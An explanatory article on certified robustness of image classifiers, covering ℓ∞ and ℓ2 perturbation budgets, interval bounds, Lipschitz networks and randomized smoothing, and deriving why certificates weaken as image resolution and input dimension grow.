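# How input dimension and image resolution limit certified robustness

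## Certificates, norms and image size

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up an image and returns a label. Small, deliberately chosen changes to those numbers can make a neural network return a different label even when a person sees no difference between the images. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the systematic study of the effect to security research by Biggio and colleagues, and to Szegedy and colleagues, who found it independently in deep image classifiers.

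A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size can change a classifier's answer on a given image. Much of the evidence on certified robustness comes from small images, 32 or 64 pixels on a side. How far it carries over to larger images depends on the method of proof and on the norm used to measure perturbations.

An image can be represented as a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. For a colour image, d equals height × width × 3. A perturbation is a second list of d numbers added to the first, and a norm measures its size as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Both are ℓp norms, in which a larger p gives more weight to the largest changes. The budget ε is the maximum perturbation size the attacker is allowed, measured in the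 chosen norm.

The two norms limit an attacker in quite different ways. Stored images usually have 256 levels per value, so on a scale from 0 to 1 one grey level is 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to eight grey levels at once. Budgets of 8 and 16 levels have had significant attention in computer vision, according to Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so an attacker who changes more pixels equally must change each one less. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, 80 levels in each of ten pixels, 25 in each of a hundred, or 8 in each of a thousand.

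### What a certificate proves

A classifier f is robust at an image x, for a budget ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. The certified radius at x is the largest ε for which someone has proved this. It cannot exceed the distance from x to the nearest image that f labels differently, and it may be much smaller. A small certified radius alone therefore does not show whether the classifier is fragile or the proof method is weak.

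Brau and colleagues point out that robustness does not imply provability, or the reverse. A network trained with heavy data augmentation may be hard to fool and yet offer no way of proving it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, since the distance to its decision boundary has a closed-form expression, but the certificate is of little use if that distance is tiny. They add that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong at x can have a valid certificate for its wrong answer. The usual measure of success is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof covers the whole budget.

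Surviving an attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. An attack is a search for an adversarial example. Finding one shows that the classifier is not robust at that image, but when a search fails, a better one might still succeed. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that attacks are heuristic and can miss adversarial examples that exist. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound when published.

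Exact checking would determine whether a network is robust at a given image, but for networks with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero) the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Practical certifiers often use an incomplete method instead, which may fail to certify an image at which the network is robust but never certifies one at which it is not.

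A network's accuracy under attack can be far higher than its certified accuracy. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images, only against attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. It kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, but a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. A second network with the same architecture, trained to be easier to verify, had 70.71% accuracy under the same attacks and 64.4% certified accuracy. Attack accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. Setting aside the smaller sample behind the certified figures, the second network's true robust accuracy therefore lies within a range of about six points, while the first network's could be anywhere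 from about 1% to 73%.

### Three ways to certify

One family of methods follows the whole set of permitted images through the network. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper bound for every intermediate value and updates them layer by layer. Relaxation methods replace each nonlinear step with a simpler region that contains it, often bounded by linear functions. This takes more computation but keeps track of some of the dependence between values. Both approaches produce a lower bound on the gap between the correct class's score and each rival score, and the image is certified if every such bound is positive. More images can be certified on a given network when the bounds are tight, meaning close to the true range of the output. Certified training puts the bound itself into the training loss. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point an attack has found,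 which underestimates the worst case, whereas certified training minimises an overestimate and so favours weights that make the bounds tight. The loosest bounds have turned out to train best, which De Palma attributes to their relative smoothness and continuity. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training, and the strongest current losses combine it with attacks. Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, the certifiable network classifies 81.55% of clean images correctly, against 88.23% for the other network, and at a budget of 8/255 the figures are 55.13% and 78.16%.

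Lipschitz networks build a limit on sensitivity into the architecture. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change, each measured in a stated norm. For a chain of layers, it is at most the product of the layers' own constants. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network, and a single run then gives a certified radius directly from the gap between the top two scores. An ordinary feed-forward network of standard layers also has a finite Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown, and the product over the layers is usually so far above it that the resulting radius is close to zero. Certified training for Lipschitz networks holds the layers to their limit through a penalty, a special parameterisation of the weights, or an optimiser restricted to admissible matrices. It also uses a loss that widens the gap between the scores.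 Brau and colleagues stress the loss, because a network with the right constant but narrow gaps gives correct certificates with radii close to zero.

Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the unmodified network (the base classifier) on each, and returns the majority vote. A slight shift of the input can change the vote only slightly, so a lopsided vote yields a certified radius. The method works with any base classifier, including networks far too large for the verifiers of the first family, but the certificate is probabilistic and slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a failure probability of 0.1%. On their graphics card, this took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet, the large photograph collection. The theorem behind the method holds regardless of how the base classifier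 was trained, but a network trained only on clean images tends to misread noisy ones, which makes the vote too even to certify anything. The basic remedy is to train on images with the same amount of noise.

### The Gaussian smoothing certificate

The smoothing certificate of Cohen and colleagues is short enough to state in full. The smoothed classifier's answer at x stays constant for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

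R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ, the noise level, is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input value. pA is the probability that the base classifier returns its most likely class on a noisy copy of x, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If pA rises to 0.99 and pB falls to 0.01, the radius grows to about 1.16.

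The proof is simplest with two classes. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all base classifiers that give the leading class a share pA of the votes at x, that class loses the most votes when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. Its share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), the formula above with pB = 1 − pA. Because the flat boundary is the worst case, this radius holds for every base classifier with the same share. It is also the largest ℓ2 radius that can be certified from pA and pB alone.

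In practice nobody knows pA exactly, so the procedure estimates a lower confidence limit from the sampled votes and sets pB to one minus that limit. This caps the radius, because even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies does not prove that pA equals 1. At a failure probability of 0.1%, the cap is a little under 4σ. Larger radii therefore require more noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, where the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%. At radius 3.0 the best choice was σ = 1.00, with 12% certified and 44% ordinary accuracy.

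The input dimension d does not appear in the formula, but the certificate still depends on image size. Both pA and the largest usable σ depend on how well the base classifier classifies noisy images of that size.

### Input dimension, difficulty and network size

The input dimension d varies by a factor of almost 200 across commonly used datasets. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes the smaller datasets, and *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives d for ImageNet at its usual working size.

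| Dataset | Image size | Classes | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 12,288 |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 1,000 | 12,288 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | 150,528 |

Some papers define d as the number of pixels rather than the number of colour values. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019), which deals with attacks on a limited number of pixels, uses d = 224 × 224 = 50,176 for ImageNet. The two counts differ by a constant factor of three, which does not affect how quantities grow with d but does matter when comparing numbers across papers.

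The decline in certified accuracy down such a table can't be attributed to d alone, because the subject matter also changes, from ten digits to a thousand kinds of object. For the two 64 × 64 rows, De Palma trained the same seven-layer architecture with the same method and the same ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Certified accuracy still roughly halved, from 27.61% on TinyImageNet to 14.12% on downscaled ImageNet. Part of the drop is misclassification, as clean accuracy fell from 43.86% to 28.62%, but the certified share of correctly classified images also fell, from about 63% to 49%.

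Resolution in the strict sense is the number of pixels used to show the same scene. To isolate its effect, Kumar and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8, added the noise at that size, and then repeated pixels to bring every image back to 32 × 32 before classification, so that the network had the same number of parameters throughout. They also compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at equal noise, and the two comparisons gave different results for the effect of increasing d. They call the rescaled setting artificial because people usually collect higher-resolution datasets for tasks that low resolution could not support. That is a fair point about practice, but it also means that a comparison across datasets cannot show the effect of extra pixels alone.

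Network size is a separate limit from image size. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other certified defences did not reach ImageNet because the task needs large networks. At the time, no exact verifier had gone beyond about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). Researchers have since partly overcome this obstacle. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled a Lipschitz network to between one and two billion parameters and report gains of up to 8% in certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 1, though their architecture was also new. Image size and network size are still connected, because a convolutional network applied to a larger image keeps the same parameters but computes more activations, and a verifier has to bound every one of them.

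Even after accounting for difficulty and network size, researchers disagree about whether the certified radius shrinks as d grows. Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images tolerate more noise, so σ and the radius can rise with resolution. But *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states that the upper limit on the same ℓ2 radius falls in proportion to 1/√d. For ℓ∞ budgets, the standard method is to divide the ℓ2 radius by √d, as the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) notes. A fixed ℓ2 radius therefore gives a smaller ℓ∞ radius as d grows, even though d does not appear in the ℓ2 formula.

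For interval and relaxation methods, the corresponding concern is that the bounds may loosen when there are more inputs to add up, so that proofs fail on images where the network is robust. If large images are the problem, lower resolution is a possible way around it. Xia and colleagues split each image into two smaller ones and smooth those. One could also shrink the image and certify the small version, but the attacker perturbs the original, so the proof carries over only if one can bound how shrinking changes a perturbation. Shrinking also discards detail that the classifier may need.

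## Why a fixed per-pixel budget is harder on larger images

Because an ℓ∞ budget applies to each value separately, the total change it permits grows with the image. The perturbations allowed by a budget ε form a cube in d dimensions, in which every entry lies between −ε and ε. The farthest points of this cube are its corners, where every entry is either ε or −ε. A corner has Euclidean length

‖δ‖₂ = √(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d.

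A perturbation that changes each of an input's d entries by ε has ℓp length ε·d^(1/p). This is εd for ℓ1 and ε√d for ℓ2, and it approaches ε as p grows. Random perturbations are also typically long. If each entry is drawn independently and uniformly between −ε and ε, the ℓ2 length is close to ε√(d/3), about 58% of the maximum.

For colour images with values from 0 to 1, ε√d takes these values:

| ℓ∞ budget | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 224 × 224 |
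|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 3.04 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 3.48 | 12.17 |

An ℓ2 radius is divided by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius because the largest ℓ∞ cube inside an ℓ2 ball of radius R has radius R/√d. At 224 × 224, √d is about 388, so the ℓ2 radius of 3.0 that Cohen and colleagues reached on some ImageNet images falls just short of covering an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Other ℓp norms with p above 2 have a similar but smaller factor, about 20 for p = 4 at the same resolution. Blum and colleagues give ε·d^(1/2−1/p) as the greatest ℓ2 distance from the center of an ℓp ball of radius ε to a point inside it, and show that the noise needed for smoothing grows with this distance.

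The ℓ2 ball also contains many perturbations that an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 cannot make. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 12.17 is enough to turn a 7 × 7 patch of pixels from black to white. A classifier may be robust to every perturbation in the ℓ∞ cube and still fail on this patch, so failing to certify the ℓ2 ball is no evidence against ℓ∞ robustness.

### A linear classifier

The effect of the norm is easiest to see in a two-class linear classifier, which computes a score s(x) = w·x + b and chooses a class by its sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To lower the score as far as possible, an ℓ∞ attacker sets each entry of δ to −ε times the sign of its weight. Each entry lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, for a total of ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ2 attacker points δ directly against w, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂. The exact robust radii are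 therefore |s(x)|/‖w‖₁ in ℓ∞ and |s(x)|/‖w‖₂ in ℓ2.

At equal ε, an ℓ∞ attacker can change a linear classifier's output by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as much as an ℓ₂ attacker can, where w is the vector of weights. This ratio is 1 if the classifier uses a single input value, and √m if m weights have the same magnitude and the rest are zero. It reaches its maximum of √d when all d weights have the same magnitude, and is about 0.8√d for weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. The ratio is far below √d only if the classifier ignores most of the image.

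Suppose every weight is 1/√d or −1/√d, so that ‖w‖₂ = 1, and the score at some image is 1. The ℓ2 radius is then 1 at every image size. The ℓ∞ radius is 1/√d, which is 4.6 grey levels at 32 × 32, 2.3 at 64 × 64 and 0.66 at 224 × 224. An 8-bit image file cannot record a change smaller than one grey level, so the radius at 224 × 224 is less than the smallest change it can store.

### The same picture with more pixels

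That calculation holds the score at 1 as d grows, but there is no general reason for the score to stay there. Copying each pixel of a 32 × 32 image into a 7 × 7 block gives a 224 × 224 image. Two images enlarged this way differ in 49 times as many values, by the same amount in each, so the ℓ2 distance between them grows 7-fold, while their ℓ∞ distance doesn't change. For a budget of 8/255, the farthest an attacker can move in ℓ2 distance is ε√d, which grows from 1.74 to 12.17, the same 7-fold increase as the distance to an image of another class.

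The linear classifier behaves the same way. If each pixel becomes a k × k block of copies, and each copy has 1/k² of the original weight, then the score of every copied image and ‖w‖₁ stay the same, while ‖w‖₂ falls by a factor of k. The ℓ∞ radius is therefore unchanged, and the ℓ2 radius is k times larger. Rescaling the weights so that ‖w‖₂ = 1 again would raise the score from 1 to k. The black-to-white patch also fits this pattern. At 32 × 32, an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 is just enough to turn one pixel from black to white, and that pixel covers the same part of the scene as the 7 × 7 patch.

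Any classifier for small images, linear or not, can also classify large ones if it first averages each block of pixels. Averaging cannot increase the largest change to any pixel, so the growth of ε√d does not by itself prove that larger images are harder to classify robustly. But methods that work through ℓ2 need a certified radius that grows in proportion to the side of the image to keep the same ℓ∞ guarantee.

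### What fine detail adds

In a real high-resolution photograph, unlike an image made of copied blocks, the pixels within a block differ from their mean. Those differences are the information that extra resolution adds. How much of it remains after an ℓ∞ attack depends on its contrast.

A mid-grey image has two patterns laid over it. The coarse pattern makes one half of the image 50 grey levels lighter and the other half 50 levels darker. The fine pattern is a checkerboard of single pixels, alternately 4 levels lighter and 4 levels darker. One classifier detects which half is lighter, and another detects which checkerboard squares are lighter. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

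The coarse pattern is safe at any resolution because erasing it takes 50 levels per value. Erasing the texture takes only 4 of the 8 levels allowed, and the attacker can use the other 4 to draw the opposite checkerboard at full strength. A classifier that relies on the texture then gives the wrong answer on both 32 × 32 and 224 × 224 images. No certificate at 8/255 can exist for this classifier, however tight the bounds, because it is not robust to changes of that size.

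If the attacker instead has an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, erasing the texture requires a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4/255 times the square root of the number of values the texture covers. That norm is 0.87 at 32 × 32, which is within the budget, but 1.74 at 64 × 64 and 6.09 at 224 × 224. The attacker can no longer erase the texture once it covers more than about 4,060 values, or a colour image of roughly 37 × 37. At 224 × 224, the whole budget, spread evenly, removes only 0.66 of the 4 levels. Adding pixels therefore makes the texture a dependable cue against a fixed ℓ2 budget, but doesn't make it any more dependable against a fixed ℓ∞ budget.

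Extra pixels can also make a network trained for ordinary accuracy more likely to rely on faint cues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a theorem about data with many weak features, each equal to a small multiple η of the label (+1 or −1) plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. With η = 0.02, the sign of one such feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. Averaging d features shrinks the noise by a factor of √d, so the sign of the average is right with probability Φ(η√d), which is 87% for 3,072 features, 98.7% for 12,288 and practically 100% for 150,528. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.04 against the label, a twenty-fifth of the noise's standard deviation, reduces these accuracies to 13%, 1.3% and practically zero. According to the theorem, on some distributions of this kind every robust classifier must ignore the weak features and therefore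 has lower ordinary accuracy.

Photographs are less extreme because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so each new one adds less than an independent feature would. Whether an ℓ∞ attacker can erase their fine detail depends on how image energy falls with spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. This is usually described by a power law, in which the power of a wave with frequency k is proportional to 1/k^α. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, measured α ≈ 3 on greyscale images from the STL-10 collection at 96 × 96, and traces observations of such laws back to 1987. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports α = 2.0 ± 0.1 for patches of one large photograph, except at the finest frequencies, where optical blur, camera calibration and post-processing affect the curve. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) cites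 an earlier collection of natural images for which α is about 1.8.

Whether α is 2 or 3 affects how energy is distributed across octaves. Each wave gets weaker as k rises, but the number of waves in an octave, from k to 2k, grows in proportion to k², so the octave's total energy scales as k^(2−α). At α = 2, every octave has the same energy, which agrees with the rule of roughly equal information per octave that Brelstaff et al. (1995) describe. At α = 3, the energy halves with each successive octave.

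For a rough calculation, suppose a 256 × 256 image has seven octaves and its pixel values have a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range. With α = 3, the finest octave has a typical contrast of about 6 grey levels, which is within a budget of 8/255, or 8 grey levels. The finest octave of a 32 × 32 version of the same scene has a typical contrast of about 16. With α = 2, every octave has a contrast of about 24 grey levels, so even the finest detail is on average well above the budget.

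The power law supports the texture example only in part. Individual waves are weaker at finer scales, but an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can wipe out an entire octave only if the spectrum is steep, and the slope depends on the subject. *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art* found that photographs of faces and of household objects have significantly different slopes from comics and cartoons, which follow α = 2. Averages also hide variation within an image, because sharp edges can supply much of the contrast while a patch of skin or sky has very little. The attacker also needs to erase only the information in an octave that the classifier uses. The size of attack that real networks withstand at each resolution therefore has to be measured.

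A larger image contains everything the smaller one did, so the best possible ℓ∞-robust accuracy need not fall as resolution rises. But the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy can widen, because any of the new detail can improve ordinary accuracy, while only detail with enough contrast to survive the perturbation can improve robust accuracy.

### Which budgets researchers use

Published ℓ∞ budgets change as images grow. The certified accuracies below are for ReLU networks. The downscaled ImageNet row comes from De Palma, and the other certified results come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

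| Dataset | Image size | ℓ∞ budget | ε√d | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 0.1 | 2.80 | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 0.3 | 8.40 | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 2/255 | 0.43 | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 0.43 | 28.19% |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 0.43 | 14.12% |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 4/255 | 6.09 | attacks only |

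MNIST has by far the largest budgets and the highest certified accuracy. A budget of 0.3 is more than 76 grey levels, but ink is close to 1 and paper close to 0, so a stroke is still distinguishable after the worst attack. As with the coarse pattern and the texture, difficulty depends on the budget relative to the contrast of the cue, so ε√d alone predicts it poorly across datasets.

The ImageNet row covers networks that researchers test with attacks rather than proofs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255 on 224 × 224 images. It took further models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks ImageNet models by accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

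These particular numbers are largely conventional. Eight grey levels was already a standard attack size, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives alignment with recent literature as the reason for its architecture and radii. Using shared budgets is reasonable because it makes methods comparable, but it doesn't show what a real attacker could do.

The accuracies suggest a more practical reason why certified work drops to 1/255 on larger images, which is that very little certified accuracy would remain at 8/255. Even on CIFAR-10, which has small images and ten classes, the newest method in the comparison reaches only about 36% at that budget. Progress there has been slow, with plain IBP already at 35.28%, whereas at 2/255 the newest method improves on IBP by nine points, from 55.99% to 65.08%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at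 8/255, where SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz network, reaches 40.39%. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the competing methods more evenly and found that recent advances were much smaller than claimed, especially at larger budgets. On downscaled ImageNet, certified accuracy is only 14% even at 1/255. De Palma did not test three additional methods on that dataset because of the computation required.

A budget of 1/255 is the smallest meaningful one for a stored 8-bit image, since it lets the attacker change each value by at most one level. Certified work at 64 × 64 already uses this minimum. Going from CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to TinyImageNet at 1/255 multiplies the input dimension d by four but divides the budget by eight, so ε√d falls from 1.74 to 0.43. Certified accuracy still drops from about 36% to 28% even though the attacker is much weaker, but TinyImageNet also has twenty times as many classes.

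## Randomized smoothing against ℓ∞ and other attacks with p above 2

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, and dividing that radius by √d turns it into an ℓ∞ guarantee. On large images, this division makes the radius much smaller. For norms with p above 2, changing the noise does not remove the dependence on d as long as the certificate uses only the class probabilities on noisy images. Three groups published proofs of this within about a year of 2019, when Cohen and colleagues suspected that some other noise would suit the ℓ∞ norm better.

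In a two-class example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, at every image size. Dividing by the square root of the input dimension gives an ℓ∞ radius of 5.4 grey levels at 32 × 32, 2.7 at 64 × 64 and 0.76 at 224 × 224. The example holds pA fixed, although a network may classify noisy images more accurately when they have more pixels.

The factor of √d is easiest to understand for a classifier that depends only on average brightness. Independent noise mostly cancels in an average. At 224 × 224, noise with a standard deviation of half the full range on every value gives the average a standard deviation of only about 0.33 grey levels. If the classifier gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies, the image's average brightness is 2.33 of these standard deviations, or 0.76 grey levels, from the classifier's threshold. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every value in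 the same direction, so the changes don't cancel, and a shift of 0.76 grey levels per value reaches the threshold.

### The limit for independent noise

Kumar and colleagues turned this brightness detector into a theorem. It covers noise whose d values are independent draws from one continuous, symmetric distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities of the two most likely classes at an image x, with p1 at least one half. Then the largest ℓp radius that any certificate can guarantee for every base classifier with these probabilities satisfies

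r ≤ σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2−1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p1) + 1/√p2).

The proof starts from the sum S of the d noise values, which has mean zero and variance dσ². With x as the origin, it uses a classifier that adds up all the input values and returns class one if the total is at most s1 and class two if it is at least s2. The thresholds are chosen so that S falls below s1 with probability p1 and above s2 with probability p2, which gives the classifier exactly the required probabilities at x.

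Now add ε to every value. The total rises by εd, and class two overtakes class one once εd exceeds (s1 + s2)/2. This perturbation has ℓp length εd^(1/p), so no valid certificate can reach beyond

(s1 + s2) / (2d^(1−1/p)).

The last step is to bound s1 and s2. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random variable lies at least s from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by s². Because S is symmetric, the probability that S is at least s is at most half of that, or dσ²/(2s²). This gives s2 ≤ σ√d/√(2p2) and s1 ≤ σ√d/√(2(1 − p1)), and substituting these bounds proves the theorem. The factor of 1/√d for ℓ∞ appears because the noise total grows like √d while the attacker's total grows like d.

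The Gaussian certificate in the ℓp norm is σ/(2d^(1/2−1/p)) × (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)), which has the same power of d as the theorem's limit. At p1 = 0.99 and p2 = 0.01, the limit is about three times the Gaussian radius. Most of that gap arises because Chebyshev's inequality is loose. For a fixed noise shape, S is nearly normal when d is large, by the central limit theorem, so s1 and s2 approach their values for Gaussian noise. Other noise shapes can therefore improve very little on the Gaussian certificate.

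Kumar and colleagues also prove a sharper limit for generalized Gaussian noise, whose density is proportional to exp(−(|z|/b)^q). Here b sets the width and q ≥ 1 sets the shape: q = 1 is Laplace noise, q = 2 is Gaussian, and large q approaches uniform noise. They replace Chebyshev's inequality with a Chernoff bound, which makes the tails fall exponentially, and get

r ≤ 2σ / d^(1/2−1/p) × (√ln(1/(1 − p1)) + √ln(1/p2)),

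for all probabilities except those within e^(−d/4) of 0 or 1. The improvement appears only at high confidence. In the two-class case at p1 = 0.999, the Chebyshev limit is 7.2 times the Gaussian radius and the Chernoff limit is 3.4 times.

Uniform noise does even worse. If every noise value is uniform between −b and b, the noisy copies of x fill a cube. Shifting the cube by ε in every coordinate leaves (1 − ε/2b)^d of its volume overlapping the original. If a classifier assigns class one to the part lost and class two to the part gained, its smoothed prediction changes once half the volume has moved out. The certified ℓp radius therefore cannot exceed 2b/d^(1−1/p), or 2√3σ/d for ℓ∞, no matter how large the majority for the top class.

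The table shows these limits on the ℓ∞ radius, in grey levels, for σ = 0.5, p1 = 0.99 and p2 = 0.01.

| Image size | Gaussian certificate | Limit for any independent noise | Limit for uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 5.4 | 16.3 | 0.14 |
| 64 × 64 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 0.036 |
| 224 × 224 | 0.76 | 2.3 | 0.003 |

For noise spread uniformly over an ℓ1 ball of radius b, the limit is 2b/d in every norm. With b fixed, the limit and the noise on each value both shrink as d grows. The limit is about 1.4σ at every image size, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each value, so we can conclude little about ℓ∞ from this theorem. Because the noise values in an ℓ1 ball are not independent, ruling out this kind of noise takes a more general argument.

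### The limit for any noise distribution

Blum and colleagues drop the assumption of independence. They consider noise distributions for which, with every base classifier, a gap of more than δ between the top two class probabilities guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within ε. For every allowed perturbation v, shifting such noise by v must change its distribution by at most δ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set.

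Otherwise, some base classifier would violate the guarantee. Suppose some v gives a distance above δ. Then the probability of some set of noisy images is more than δ higher at x than at x + v. A base classifier can return class one more often inside this set than outside it, with the rates chosen so that class one gets exactly half the votes at x + v. Class one then leads by more than δ at x, so the guarantee should apply, but the vote at x + v is a tie.

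Noise must be wide if shifting it barely changes its distribution. In one dimension, if a shift of length L changes the distribution by at most δ, no interval of length L can contain more than δ of the probability. The noise must therefore spread over at least 1/δ such intervals, so its typical size is at least on the order of L/δ.

An ℓ∞ budget makes L as large as ε√d, the distance to a corner of the cube, and it does so in many directions at once. Blum and colleagues show that at least d/2 mutually perpendicular vectors have nearly this length, by combining entries of ε and −ε in patterns like stripes and checkerboards. The noise must be wide along each of them. By the Pythagorean theorem, the mean squares along perpendicular directions add up, and dividing the total by d gives the average mean square per value, which is at least

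(ε² · d^(1−2/p) / 800) × (1 − δ)/δ².

For ℓ2, the same argument gives only directions of length ε, so its bound on the variance does not depend on d. For ℓ∞, the required variance grows in proportion to d. Concentrating the noise in a few pixels does not avoid this, because removing the noisiest values leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. For 99% of the values, the variance must still grow in proportion to d, with a constant up to 100 times smaller.

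For a budget of 8/255 at 224 × 224, ε²d is 148 and ε²d/800 is 0.185. The required noise depends on δ. The next table gives the minimum root-mean-square noise per value, on a scale where the full pixel range is 1. It also gives the minimum for independent noise, according to the first theorem of Kumar and colleagues, and the amount of Gaussian noise that is sufficient. All figures are for two classes.

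| Gap δ | Any noise, at least | Independent noise, at least | Gaussian noise that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.1 | 11.5 | 97 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 8.6 | 18 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 0.98 | 0.062 | 1.7 | 5.2 |

The general theorem is a weak obstacle at this image size because its constant is only 1/800. At a gap of 0.5 it requires noise of 0.61, less than the σ = 1.00 that Cohen and colleagues used on ImageNet. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant, and their result is valuable for its growth rate. That rate cannot be improved, since Gaussian noise with σ proportional to ε√d/δ is stable enough under shifts. The requirement is much stricter for independent noise, whose standard deviation must be 1.7 times the full pixel range even at a gap of 0.98. Gaussian noise needs about 3.2 times that range even if all 100,000 copies in the usual procedure agree.

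The paper's proof also supports the claim that large values must be common in independent noise. The paper goes further and concludes that the noise must be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian. This is too strong, because sufficiently wide Gaussian noise also meets the requirement.

### Noise that varies from image to image

Kumar and colleagues ended by recommending noise that depends on the input. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved a limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that also covers such noise, because their theorem allows the noise distribution to vary in any way from image to image.

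The limit on ε assumes that smoothing is both robust and minimally accurate. Robustness means that a class with probability 1/2 + s at an image must keep probability at least 1/2 everywhere within ε of it. Minimal accuracy means that for any two images at distance 1 or more, some base classifier must have smoothed class probabilities that differ by at least a fixed amount a between the two images. This rules out noise so wide that every image looks the same. If s/a is below a certain constant, then ε is at most of order 1/√d for ℓ∞ and at most of order d^(−1/2+1/p) for other p above 2. For p up to 2, the limit does not shrink with d.

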